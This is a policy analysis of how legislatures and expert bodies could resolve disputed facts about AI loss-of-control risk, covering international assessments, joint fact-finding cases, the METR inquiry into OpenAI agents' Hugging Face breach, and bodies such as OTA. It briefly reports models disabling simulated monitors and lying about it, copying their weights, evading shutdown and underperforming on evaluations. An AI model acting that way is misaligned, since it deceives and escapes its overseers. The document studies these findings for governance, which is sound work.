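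The climate dispute has also left the Academies with determined critics in charge of two House committees. If the Academies started a report on AI on their own initiative, or with money from an AI safety foundation or a developer, those critics would have an easy reason to ignore it. They would find it harder to dismiss a study that members of both parties had requested, especially if both had agreed on the questions before anyone knew who would answer them.

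## How do international AI assessments handle disagreement?

Two international groups of experts have written about loss of control of AI, which the National Academies have not studied. Each publishes a *scientific assessment*, a report that summarises the evidence, including disagreements, without necessarily reaching one agreed judgement. Its authors do not all have to endorse every finding, whereas the members of an Academies committee normally do.

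The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report that July.

### Who writes the two reports

The Safety Report grew out of a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. According to the UK government (2025), Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the report and provides its staff until the report has a long-term international home. Bengio heads a team of more than 30 writers, and outside specialists review their early drafts. Later drafts go to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers consider all the reviewers' comments but can reject them, and the text does not need any government's approval.

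The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives the rules for settling disputes on the first edition. Bengio and the staff first try to get the advisory panel to agree, and if they fail, Bengio decides.

This gives a lot of power to one scientist with well-known views, who publicly supported California's SB 1047. But the contributors to the second edition did not all share those views. Geoffrey Hinton was a senior adviser, and so was Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, so being listed means that a person could object to drafts but doesn't imply that they agreed with the final text.

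The UN panel's 40 members write their report themselves. The UN Secretary-General recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. They serve as individuals and do not take instructions from governments. They wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They plan to consult outside experts more widely, but they describe no outside review of this first text.

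The panel's members say the report represents their "broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point. It contains no dissents. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them. The preliminary report gives the number of meetings but not the method for settling disagreements, so a reader cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a given sentence or only a majority. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed notes of dissent, which would have solved this problem.

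A witness would be exaggerating if they told a committee that the UN panel and the Safety Report had reached the same conclusion independently. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of its other members were senior advisers to the report. The panel repeatedly cites the report and borrows its idea of an "evidence dilemma".

### The American objections

The United States supported the first Safety Report in 2025. It commented on drafts of the second but declined to sign it, for reasons that remain unclear.

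The United States objected more publicly to the UN panel. The resolution that created the panel passed without a vote in August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and voted against them. The count was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

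The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The panel had not yet met, so the objection was to the UN's role, not to any scientific finding. Ukraine, which abstained, made the narrower complaint that the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank could be a conflict of interest.

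Two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel even though the US government opposed it. Members of Congress who dislike the panel's conclusions can point to that opposition. But governments do not approve the panel's text, so the United States could not weaken or block it.

### What the reports conclude about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues argue that people could lose control of AI only if AI systems had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so.

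Most of the evidence on ability comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied files to new servers after researchers told it the files were its own code and *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

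The assessments are less sure about how AI systems will tend to behave. A system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing, as when researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody knows whether mistakes like this would become dangerous in a much more capable system.

Opportunity depends on whether people let an AI system run code, spend money or operate a power grid. Competition may push companies to allow more than is safe.

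The table compares what each report presents as established, uncertain or disputed.

| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Models have undermined simulated oversight in laboratories. Current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. | AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid shutdown. Reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. The risk grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act. |
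| Uncertain | When systems might gain the necessary abilities, whether today's misbehaviour would grow into something worse, and whether current safety research will be enough | Whether AI that writes AI companies' code will speed up progress, and what happens when many agents interact |
| Disputed | How likely loss of control is, how severe it would be, and which abilities it would take | Nothing |

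On the main dispute, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others disagree, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the first view and four for the second. A legislator can use these citations to find the arguments, but not to learn how many experts hold each view.

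The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, and its members did this well when they covered the economy. They report estimates of AI's effect ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and they explain that forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI. They also list questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence, including how AI will affect jobs and how much it helps terrorists make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, though the panel says the list is only a set of examples.

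The two reports are compatible, because current systems could be too weak to escape control even if nobody has a reliable way to control stronger ones. But a committee that read only the UN report would not learn that some experts think the danger is implausible.

The panel also supports one of its main claims poorly. It says that reliable methods of control "remain underdeveloped" and cites a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose chief executive told senators in 2023 to expect a loss of control. A 2015 paper cannot show that researchers have made too little progress since then. The claim is probably right anyway, because Bengio and colleagues, who cite much newer sources, also call the problem unsolved.

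News coverage removed more of the detail. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, wrote that the panel had reached the "startling conclusion" that nobody can guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel itself made a narrower claim, that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions. Neither statement is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, since scientists cannot guarantee the safety of most technologies.

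Some of the Safety Report's findings went out of date quickly. Its evidence ends in November 2025, when agents still failed at long tasks, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 kept going for days. Neither report covers that incident. Bengio's team published two updates between the Safety Report's first and second editions, and the UN panel can issue short briefs between its annual reports, so a committee should ask for the latest update as well as the main report.

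Committee staff could use the Safety Report to check testimony. In it, Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests and that some score lower when a high score would restrict their use, which partly supports Daniel Kokotajlo's warning to senators about safety evaluations. But Kokotajlo went further than the report by concluding that evaluations will soon reveal almost nothing about how models will behave in new situations, and a senator could have asked him why.

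### Summarising evidence and forming a consensus

Suppose three studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether a safety test predicts how a model behaves in real use. An assessment would describe all three and report that they conflict. To form a consensus, the researchers who ran the studies would have to meet, work out why their results differ, perhaps run a fourth study together, and then state what they all accept.

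Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI has good summaries of evidence but no established way to form a consensus. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the Safety Report, considers it the best summary available but thinks its authors should not take on the second job as well. He would give that job to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He suggests starting with three trials:

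- a working group that meets throughout the year
- a category of conference papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence
- public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a board of experts selects authors for their knowledge and to balance countries and disciplines. The authors reach agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms, each tied to a range of probabilities, and can set out rival interpretations.

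Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Neither AI report has a step like this. Line-by-line approval is slow and gives governments a chance to tone down findings they dislike. But a government that has approved every line cannot easily disown the result, whereas the United States can easily disown both AI reports.

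Bommasani proposes starting with two questions that lawmakers already face and that are narrower than the probability of a catastrophe. The first is which tests of AI models are good enough for a law to require, and the second is how a law should define the models it covers. President Biden's 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Some researchers defend such limits, some would combine them with other measures, and others think they are a poor guide to risk. Governor Newsom had a similar doubt about SB 1047, and an agreed answer from researchers might have improved the bill.

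Bommasani expects some AI researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He points out that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has kept widening its scope since the 1980s. He expects others to object that researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that opponents can still agree on how to measure something. Disagreement seems a serious obstacle to consensus on forecasts of catastrophe, but much less so on the two questions he chose.

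He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in what the law requires. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. That is too optimistic, because the conference cannot easily replace its main funders, or the many researchers who work for them, the way it can replace a reviewer.

### Does consensus hide the worst outcomes?

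Critics of the IPCC argue that seeking consensus can make severe outcomes look less likely than they are. As Bommasani summarises the argument, scientists can most easily agree on the expected outcome, for which they have numbers, so they may leave out or play down extreme possibilities that policymakers also need to know about.

The best-known example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of this century. The range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to agree on a number. An engineer who designed a sea wall from that range could easily have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

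In the IPCC's defence, the 2007 report stated what the range omitted and warned that larger rises were possible. If it had included a figure that many of its authors considered a guess, critics could have used that figure to attack the rest of the report. In 2021 the IPCC found a better solution without giving up consensus. It gave a range that its authors considered likely, and added separately that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out.

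The argument applies even more strongly to AI because, as Bommasani notes, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. An AI report limited to what all its contributors accepted could describe laboratory tests in detail and never mention extinction. The UN report leaves out extinction, but it also leaves out the experts who think loss of control is implausible, so the search for broad agreement may have removed the reassuring view as well as the most frightening one.

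Bengio and colleagues include both views, but give no probabilities for loss of control. A legislator who reads that "some experts" consider extinction plausible cannot tell whether those experts mean a chance of 1% or 50%, and would have to look for the answer in expert surveys. The next edition could follow the IPCC's 2021 example by stating what nearly all its authors accept about current systems, then separately describing the worst outcomes they cannot rule out, with the range of probabilities that experts give.

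## When does joint fact-finding work?

In *joint fact-finding*, the parties to a dispute commission a study together. They choose the questions, experts and methods, and then all examine the same evidence. This can help when nobody has done the right study. International assessments are little help in that case because they summarise existing studies. Mediators have used joint fact-finding mostly in environmental disputes, where each side would otherwise hire its own scientists and argue about whose were better.

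Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007), in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*, describe how it works in the United States. A government agency that has to make a decision convenes the process and usually brings in a professional mediator. There are six steps:

1. The mediator finds out who has a stake in the decision and what they want, and whether a joint study would help.
2. The parties' representatives agree on ground rules, including how to deal with conflicting data, and list the technical questions they need answered.
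3. They turn those into questions that research can answer, and choose methods and experts that all of them accept.
4. The experts do the study and check in with the parties as they go.
5. The parties and experts review the results together, including how far they depend on particular assumptions.
6. They present the findings jointly, and the agency makes its decision.

The agency still makes the final decision, but it must accept a written statement from the group and answer for any decision to ignore it. The group needs only an overwhelming majority, not unanimity. The experts stay in the discussion after they finish their report, though Karl and colleagues think they should probably not argue for a particular policy.

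Karl and colleagues think it is impossible to keep the facts apart from the politics, as Kantrowitz wanted his science court to do, because scientists have to make assumptions that involve values when the data are uncertain. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005), an essay in the philosophy of science, argues that those values should reflect the public's. For example, an epidemiologist has to decide how large an excess of cancers is worth acting on, and a worried parent and a factory owner will want different thresholds. If both help to set the threshold before they see the data, neither can later pick the one that suits them.

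MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* warns that parties who use the same results may still disagree about what to do, because they will still hold different values and may read the data differently.

### Oil tankers in Alaska

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Shipping companies and regulators then introduced safety measures, such as tugs that escort loaded tankers and can hold one that loses power. By 1995 people disagreed about how well these measures worked and whether the Sound needed more.

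*The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* (Merrick, van Dorp and colleagues, 2002) reports that earlier safety studies in the sound had set one side's experts against the other's. For a study done in 1996, five shipping companies instead formed a committee with the US Coast Guard, Alaska's environment department and a citizens' council, whose representatives were fishermen and environmentalists. The committee hired a single team of analysts to do the study, which cost $2 million, according to Innovations Report's *Risk of future Exxon Valdez declines 92% since risk assessment, safety measures*.

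The committee insisted on local data because worldwide accident figures might not apply to the Sound. Each company handed over confidential records of mechanical failures. There was no reliable local data on human error, so the analysts asked experienced captains, pilots and engineers to compare pairs of situations that differed in one respect, such as whether there was ice in the shipping lane, and say which was more likely to end in a collision. They combined the answers with the records in a computer simulation of 25 years of traffic.

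The model estimated that the measures taken since 1989 had cut the frequency of accidents by 75%, and that further measures could cut it by another 68%. If the second figure applies to the accidents that remained, 8% of the original number would be left (0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08), a total reduction of 92%. Both figures come from a simulation, not from counts of real accidents.

Most people on the Sound had expected groundings to be the most likely accident, but in the model it was collisions with fishing boats, few of which were big enough to pierce a tanker's hull. The model also showed that escort tugs returning to port could hit outbound tankers, and that these collisions accounted for a large share of the oil tankers were predicted to spill. Someone hired to argue for more escorts would have had no reason to look for that risk. The parties then spent millions of dollars on safety measures based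 on the results.

Merrick and colleagues had reason to think well of the study because they carried it out. The committee also asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, for an outside review. In 1998 the council warned that the study might be biased, that it might neglect people who had no seat on the committee, and that the analysts might have lost their independence. Constant contact with the parties had helped the analysts win their trust, but it also gave the parties chances to influence the findings.

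### Cancer in a Maine mill valley

In the early 1990s some people in four towns in western Maine blamed a paper mill for cancer rates they thought were unusually high. The mill employed about 35% of the area's workers, and others feared the accusation would ruin the economy. In 1994 state and federal environmental agencies and local residents set up a coalition that included businesses, unions, health workers and environmental groups. The federal agency paid for it, because residents would not have trusted a study the mill had paid for.

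Some members of the coalition wanted to know whether cancer was more common locally than elsewhere in Maine, and others wanted to know whether the mill caused it. They settled on the first question. After arguing about possible experts' undisclosed interests, they chose an epidemiologist to study it. The members could not agree on what his results meant, and neither could the outside reviewers they asked. The coalition published a range of interpretations. Nine of the ten members of its technical group accepted the group's report, and the tenth added a letter of objection.

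The coalition never established whether the four towns had a cancer cluster. The towns had only 15,000 people in total, so chance alone could probably have moved their cancer rates a good deal. The process led to free health screening, help for people who wanted to smoke less, and subsidies to remove radon from homes, but apparently to no change at the mill.

Karl and colleagues call this a success because residents learned to work together. That is generous, since the coalition did not settle the one fact it set out to settle. Susskind also founded the Consensus Building Institute, which supplied the mediators.

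### Salmon and dams on the Snake River

Salmon in the Snake River, a tributary of the Columbia in the north-western United States, declined steeply from the mid-1970s. Young fish have to pass eight federal dams to reach the sea, but overfishing, hatcheries, damaged habitat and changes in the ocean could also have caused the decline. Three groups of agencies each had a computer model, and the assumptions in each generally favoured its sponsor's policy.

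The National Marine Fisheries Service had to protect the endangered fish, and a court had told it to consult state and tribal biologists. In 1995 the service started a joint process called PATH, which its facilitators, Marmorek and Peters, describe in *Finding a PATH toward Scientific Collaboration* (2001). The work involved about 30 scientists from a dozen agencies, lasted almost five years and cost $7 million.

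The scientists merged the three models and tested which disagreements affected the results. For one kind of salmon, only seven of 14 uncertain assumptions had much effect. The agencies had argued fiercely about how many young fish survived the trip past the dams, but this turned out to have little effect. The results depended more on why fish died later, in the estuary and the ocean, and on whether fish that the government had carried past the dams in barges and trucks died more often afterwards. Four outside scientists judged how likely each remaining explanation was, but their judgements did not change which policy came out best. That policy was usually to draw down the reservoirs behind four of the dams so that the river could run naturally.

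In December 2000 the fisheries service decided to keep running the dams much as before and to rely on better habitat, hatcheries and fishing rules. It used an analysis by its own science centre in Seattle and did not accept PATH's main conclusions. Marmorek and Peters suggest several reasons:

- The Seattle centre's senior scientists had taken little part.
- PATH usually delivered its results months late, in reports that non-specialists found hard to follow.
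- The service was under political pressure not to draw down the reservoirs, and probably did not want to depend on a process it could not control.

Facilitators have an obvious motive to blame politics rather than their own analysis. Columbia Basin Bulletin's *ISAB Prefers NMFS New Model Over PATH* reported that an independent board of scientists, the ISAB, leaned towards the service's new model, so the service may also have had scientific reasons. By 2001 the region had at least five competing analyses, and the ISAB warned of a "collision of models" in its *Model Synthesis Report* (2001).

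PATH did keep the agencies out of court for a while. The fisheries service had faced about six lawsuits in 1993 and 1994, but none of the participating agencies sued it while PATH was running.

### What the successful cases had in common

Most of what is known about joint fact-finding comes from people who practise it. Karl and colleagues chose three successful cases and acknowledge that others went less well. There seems to be no large study comparing disputes where the parties used the method with similar disputes where they did not. Any list of conditions for success is therefore inferred from a few cases.

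The parties need a reason to bargain. In San Jose, California, a conservation district threatened in 1996 to sue over a flood-control project on the Guadalupe River, but offered to negotiate. The two sides formed a joint group in June 1997. Its technical experts spent seven months comparing each plan's effects on the river's capacity and water temperature, and by July 1998 all the parties had ratified a plan. In Alaska, the shipping companies knew that cleaning up after the Exxon Valdez oil spill had cost an estimated $2.2 billion.

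Joint fact-finding also needs a question that the available data can answer, which the Maine coalition lacked, and shared access to that data. The Alaskan study would have been much weaker if the companies had kept their failure records to themselves.

*A neutral convener or mediator* matters too, but one side can pay. The San Jose project's sponsors paid for the mediators and a technical consultant, and the mediators' contract made them accountable to the whole group. PATH had neutral facilitators and still failed to change the decision, which suggests that the people whose advice the decision-maker trusts also have to take part from the start.

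These conditions rule out a joint study of how likely people are to lose control of AI. Narrower questions about present systems might qualify if companies shared their data.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The nearest AI precedent for access to such data is the inquiry held after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

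| | Terms of the inquiry |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, on which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned and behaved |
| Excluded | How well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation |
| Time on site | Six days in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages to each other, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. No direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the main model involved |
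| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

OpenAI had planned for two days, and the extra time made a large difference. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. In their draft reports they pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. Until the third visit, they thought a term that kept appearing in the records meant a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name.

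The published report is open about what OpenAI removed. It begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

The investigators' independence is harder to judge. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model, and the investigators could not rule out that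 it had misled them. Future investigators should at least repeat the main analyses with another company's model.

Kokotajlo complained to senators that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents. METR also wants more access than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations.

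OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. It is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the outside investigators' work as a "third-party assessment" that informed its analysis. But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit, as Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* points out. So a legislator should not take the METR report as an endorsement of OpenAI's version.

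The inquiry was valuable, but it was not joint fact-finding, because Hugging Face, sceptics of AI risk and legislators had no part in choosing the questions or the investigators. Someone who already distrusted METR would have little new reason to accept its findings.

### A joint study of AI's effect on AI research

A legislature could commission a joint study of how much AI speeds up AI research. The answer matters to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts rely on METR's rough estimate of that speedup, and to Kapoor and colleagues, who distrust the usual tests.

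The parties would first have to agree on what "speeds up" means. Suppose writing code takes half of a research team's time on a project, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. One witness could truthfully tell a committee that AI has made coding ten times faster, while another could truthfully say that it has less than doubled the speed of the project.

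The chair and the senior minority member of a congressional committee could convene the study together, and their staff should sit in on it so that the committee treats the result as its own. The other parties could be three leading developers, the AI Futures Project, and Kapoor and his co-authors. METR should also be a party rather than the neutral analyst, because it has already published an estimate. All the parties would choose a mediator and a team of statisticians together, and Congress would pay.

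Since some programmers now avoid working without AI, the study could compare current tools with tools from a year earlier. Each developer would list short research projects that it planned to do anyway, and the statisticians would randomly assign each project to a team with either the current or the older tools. Both teams would get the same computing power. Reviewers who did not know which tools a team had used would check the quality of the results.

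If projects took 12 weeks on average with the older tools and 8 with the current ones, the speed-up over the year would be 12/8 = 1.5x. Another 1.5x speed-up the next year would make 2.25x over two years, though the errors in the two estimates would also combine.

Faster projects don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a team could finish more experiments that yield nothing useful. The developers would therefore also supply records of how much computing power they needed, at different dates, to train a model to a fixed standard. If projects had sped up a lot but the computing power needed was falling no faster than before, the people who expect an explosion in AI progress would need to explain why.

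Rival companies have shared sensitive material before. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. The companies then approved which of that evidence METR could publish. In the joint study, companies would be able to remove trade secrets but not the estimated speed-up, and the mediator would rule on disputed cuts.

**Revising the findings.** To avoid a repeat of the Geneva quarrel over new data, the parties to an AI study could sign these rules before it began:

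1. The statisticians write down in advance which data they will use. After that, they can drop data only if every party agrees.
2. They repeat the study every six months. The newest estimate becomes the official one, and the older ones stay public with their dates.
3. If the parties change the method, the statisticians use both the old and the new method once on the same data, so that nobody mistakes a change in method for a change in AI.
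4. No party can veto a result. A party that rejects one must say which data or assumption it disputes and what test would change its mind, and the report prints its answer.

Before the first results arrive, each party should also write down the speed-up it expects. If one predicted 1.1 and another 2.5, a result of 1.5 would give both reason to reconsider, but they still would not know whether faster research will end in a loss of control.

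Companies may be unwilling to take part, because teams with older tools would probably work more slowly and no company wants to fall behind its rivals. That is a reason to keep the sample small and start all three companies at the same time. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all said they want a slowdown. Kokotajlo argued that a real slowdown would show in the trend of progress towards automated research, so a company could use the study to prove it meant what it said. If the companies refused, a legislature could require them by law to disclose the records, but forcing them to run a good experiment would be much harder.

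## What can a legislature set up or require for itself?

From 1974 to 1995, Congress had its own staff to examine disputed technical claims, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created by law in 1972. OTA wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors.

### How OTA worked

Six senators and six representatives sat on OTA's governing board, with equal numbers from each party no matter who held the majority. A full study usually went like this:

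1. A committee asked for the study, and the board decided whether OTA should do it.
2. A small team of OTA's own staff ran the study and hired contractors for specialised parts.
3. OTA appointed an advisory panel of specialists and people with opposing interests, such as companies, unions and environmental groups.
4. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts but did not have to approve the text. The staff remained responsible for it.
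5. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board voted on whether to release it.

OTA reports normally set out several policy options and their likely effects, without recommending one. That left value questions to elected members. Since the panel didn't have to sign anything, the staff could describe a disagreement without negotiating wording that everyone accepted, which is something a National Academies committee has to negotiate.

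### The missile-defence paper

In April 1984, a year after President Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet missiles, OTA published a background paper on directed-energy weapons in space. Ashton Carter, a physicist who had seen the classified research and later became defence secretary, wrote the paper and concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely for national policy to depend on it. The Defense Department said the paper contained serious errors and asked OTA to withdraw it. OTA had outside specialists examine the complaints, then refused to withdraw the paper.

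Carter had tested Reagan's own claim about making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". But Carter's conclusion did not refute supporters such as Robert Jastrow, who thought an imperfect shield was worth having.

The paper was also easier to attack because one person had written it. OTA's full assessment followed in 1985, and its advisory panel included people on different sides of the debate. The assessment found that the United States could not assure its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. This was close to Carter's conclusion, but the Pentagon could no longer treat it as one physicist's opinion.

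OTA had access to secrets, but it could not always publish what it learned from them. In another report on the programme in 1988, it had to leave out most of the material on Soviet countermeasures because the Defense Department would not clear that material for release.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that it was too slow, since many of its studies took more than a year, and that other bodies could do the same work. The House voted to continue its functions within the Library of Congress, but the final budget gave OTA only enough money to shut down.

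Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) a "resounding success" and blames its closure on conservative hostility to independent expertise. Some Republicans still remembered OTA's missile-defence paper, but it was eleven years old by then. Pressure to cut the budget and delays in OTA's reports explain the closure at least as much. OTA's neutrality may also have hurt it, because few members will fight hard for an office that never takes their side.

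Moran wants Congress to rebuild the office, partly because six of the largest technology companies together employ two lobbyists for every three members. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it would mainly need to fund the office and appoint a board.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does some of OTA's old work. Its technology assessments also offer policy options, and its quick consultations are much faster than OTA's usual work. But GAO has no bipartisan board of legislators to choose its studies and defend them afterwards. Members often use GAO for questions about government and law. For example, the Republican leaders of the House Science Committee asked it to find out which federal and state laws already apply to AI and where there are gaps, according to MeriTalk's *House GOP Leaders Seek GAO Review of AI Laws Nationwide*.

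GAO can do that from public documents. A dispute about what a company's AI agents did would be harder, because GAO has broad rights to federal agencies' records but no general right to a private company's.

### A commission or a select committee?

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would give Congress a temporary body on AI. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission that would report within six months. Zoë Baird used to advise the commerce secretary on technology and is now at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The center's own proposal, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, argues that the threat from automated AI research is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

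A joint select committee is a temporary committee of senators and representatives. Congress decides its powers in the resolution that creates it.

| | Baird's commission | A joint select committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Legislators, former officials, AI developers, public-interest groups and independent specialists | Senators and representatives |
| Power to demand records | None in the proposal | Subpoenas, if Congress grants them |
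| Power over laws | Recommends | Can draft bills, if Congress allows it |
| Speed | First report in six months | Congress can set a deadline |
| Rival experts | Some would be members and deliberate together | They would testify as witnesses |

Baird wants the commission to answer four questions: what the government's role is and what capabilities it lacks, what duties developers and users of AI should have, how information about risks should reach regulators, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird does not want Congress to wait for the answers before requiring government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies.

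Her model is the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, gathered a task force that took six months to draw up a plan for sharing intelligence. The official 9/11 Commission absorbed the task force's recommendations over the next 20 months. This shows that a private group can work that fast, but it is weaker evidence that a commission created by Congress can. The 9/11 Commission also had the power to issue subpoenas, and used it. Without that power, an AI commission would depend on companies to provide evidence voluntarily, and some of those companies would have seats on it.

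Baird hopes the commission's members would explore each other's views in depth, which five-minute testimony doesn't allow. But she writes that once an industry warns of catastrophe from its own products, the debate about whether government needs to act "should be over". A sceptic could join the commission, but its agenda would assume that government needs to act, which is one of the points in dispute. The industry's warnings are not conclusive. Baird says industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation. Some do, however, when the rules suit them. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put American tobacco under federal regulation, while smaller rivals complained that it would protect the market leader.

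A joint committee could have much more power. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which held the 1957 fallout hearings, could write bills as well as question officials, and its members came to know the subject well. But they grew close to the nuclear programme they oversaw, and critics accused them of promoting it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

A legislature can give a committee power and a deadline and still not get agreement. In 2011 Congress set up a joint select committee on the federal deficit, with six members from each party, and guaranteed a quick vote on any bill it proposed. The committee missed its deadline without agreeing on one.

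Senators have proposed a version for their own chamber. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested one in a November letter to Democratic leaders (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He argued that it could complement existing committees and position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. The second reason would make Republicans less willing to accept the committee's findings.

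The House already has a bipartisan group, though a weaker one. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that 26 members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on 19 November. It plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after a security incident. A caucus is an informal group, so it can invite OpenAI but cannot require it to attend.

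Party control also matters because, as The Next Web points out, members of the minority cannot convene hearings or issue subpoenas. House Democrats who wanted AI executives to testify under oath therefore had to ask the Republican speaker. The midterm elections changed this in the Senate, where Hickenlooper expected his party to hold as many as 56 seats. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Democrats also plan to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws.

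### What state laws make companies disclose

A disclosure law makes companies report regularly, including on problems that nobody outside the company has heard of, whereas a committee can use a subpoena to get evidence about something it already suspects. Three states have passed disclosure laws for the largest developers.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
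| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

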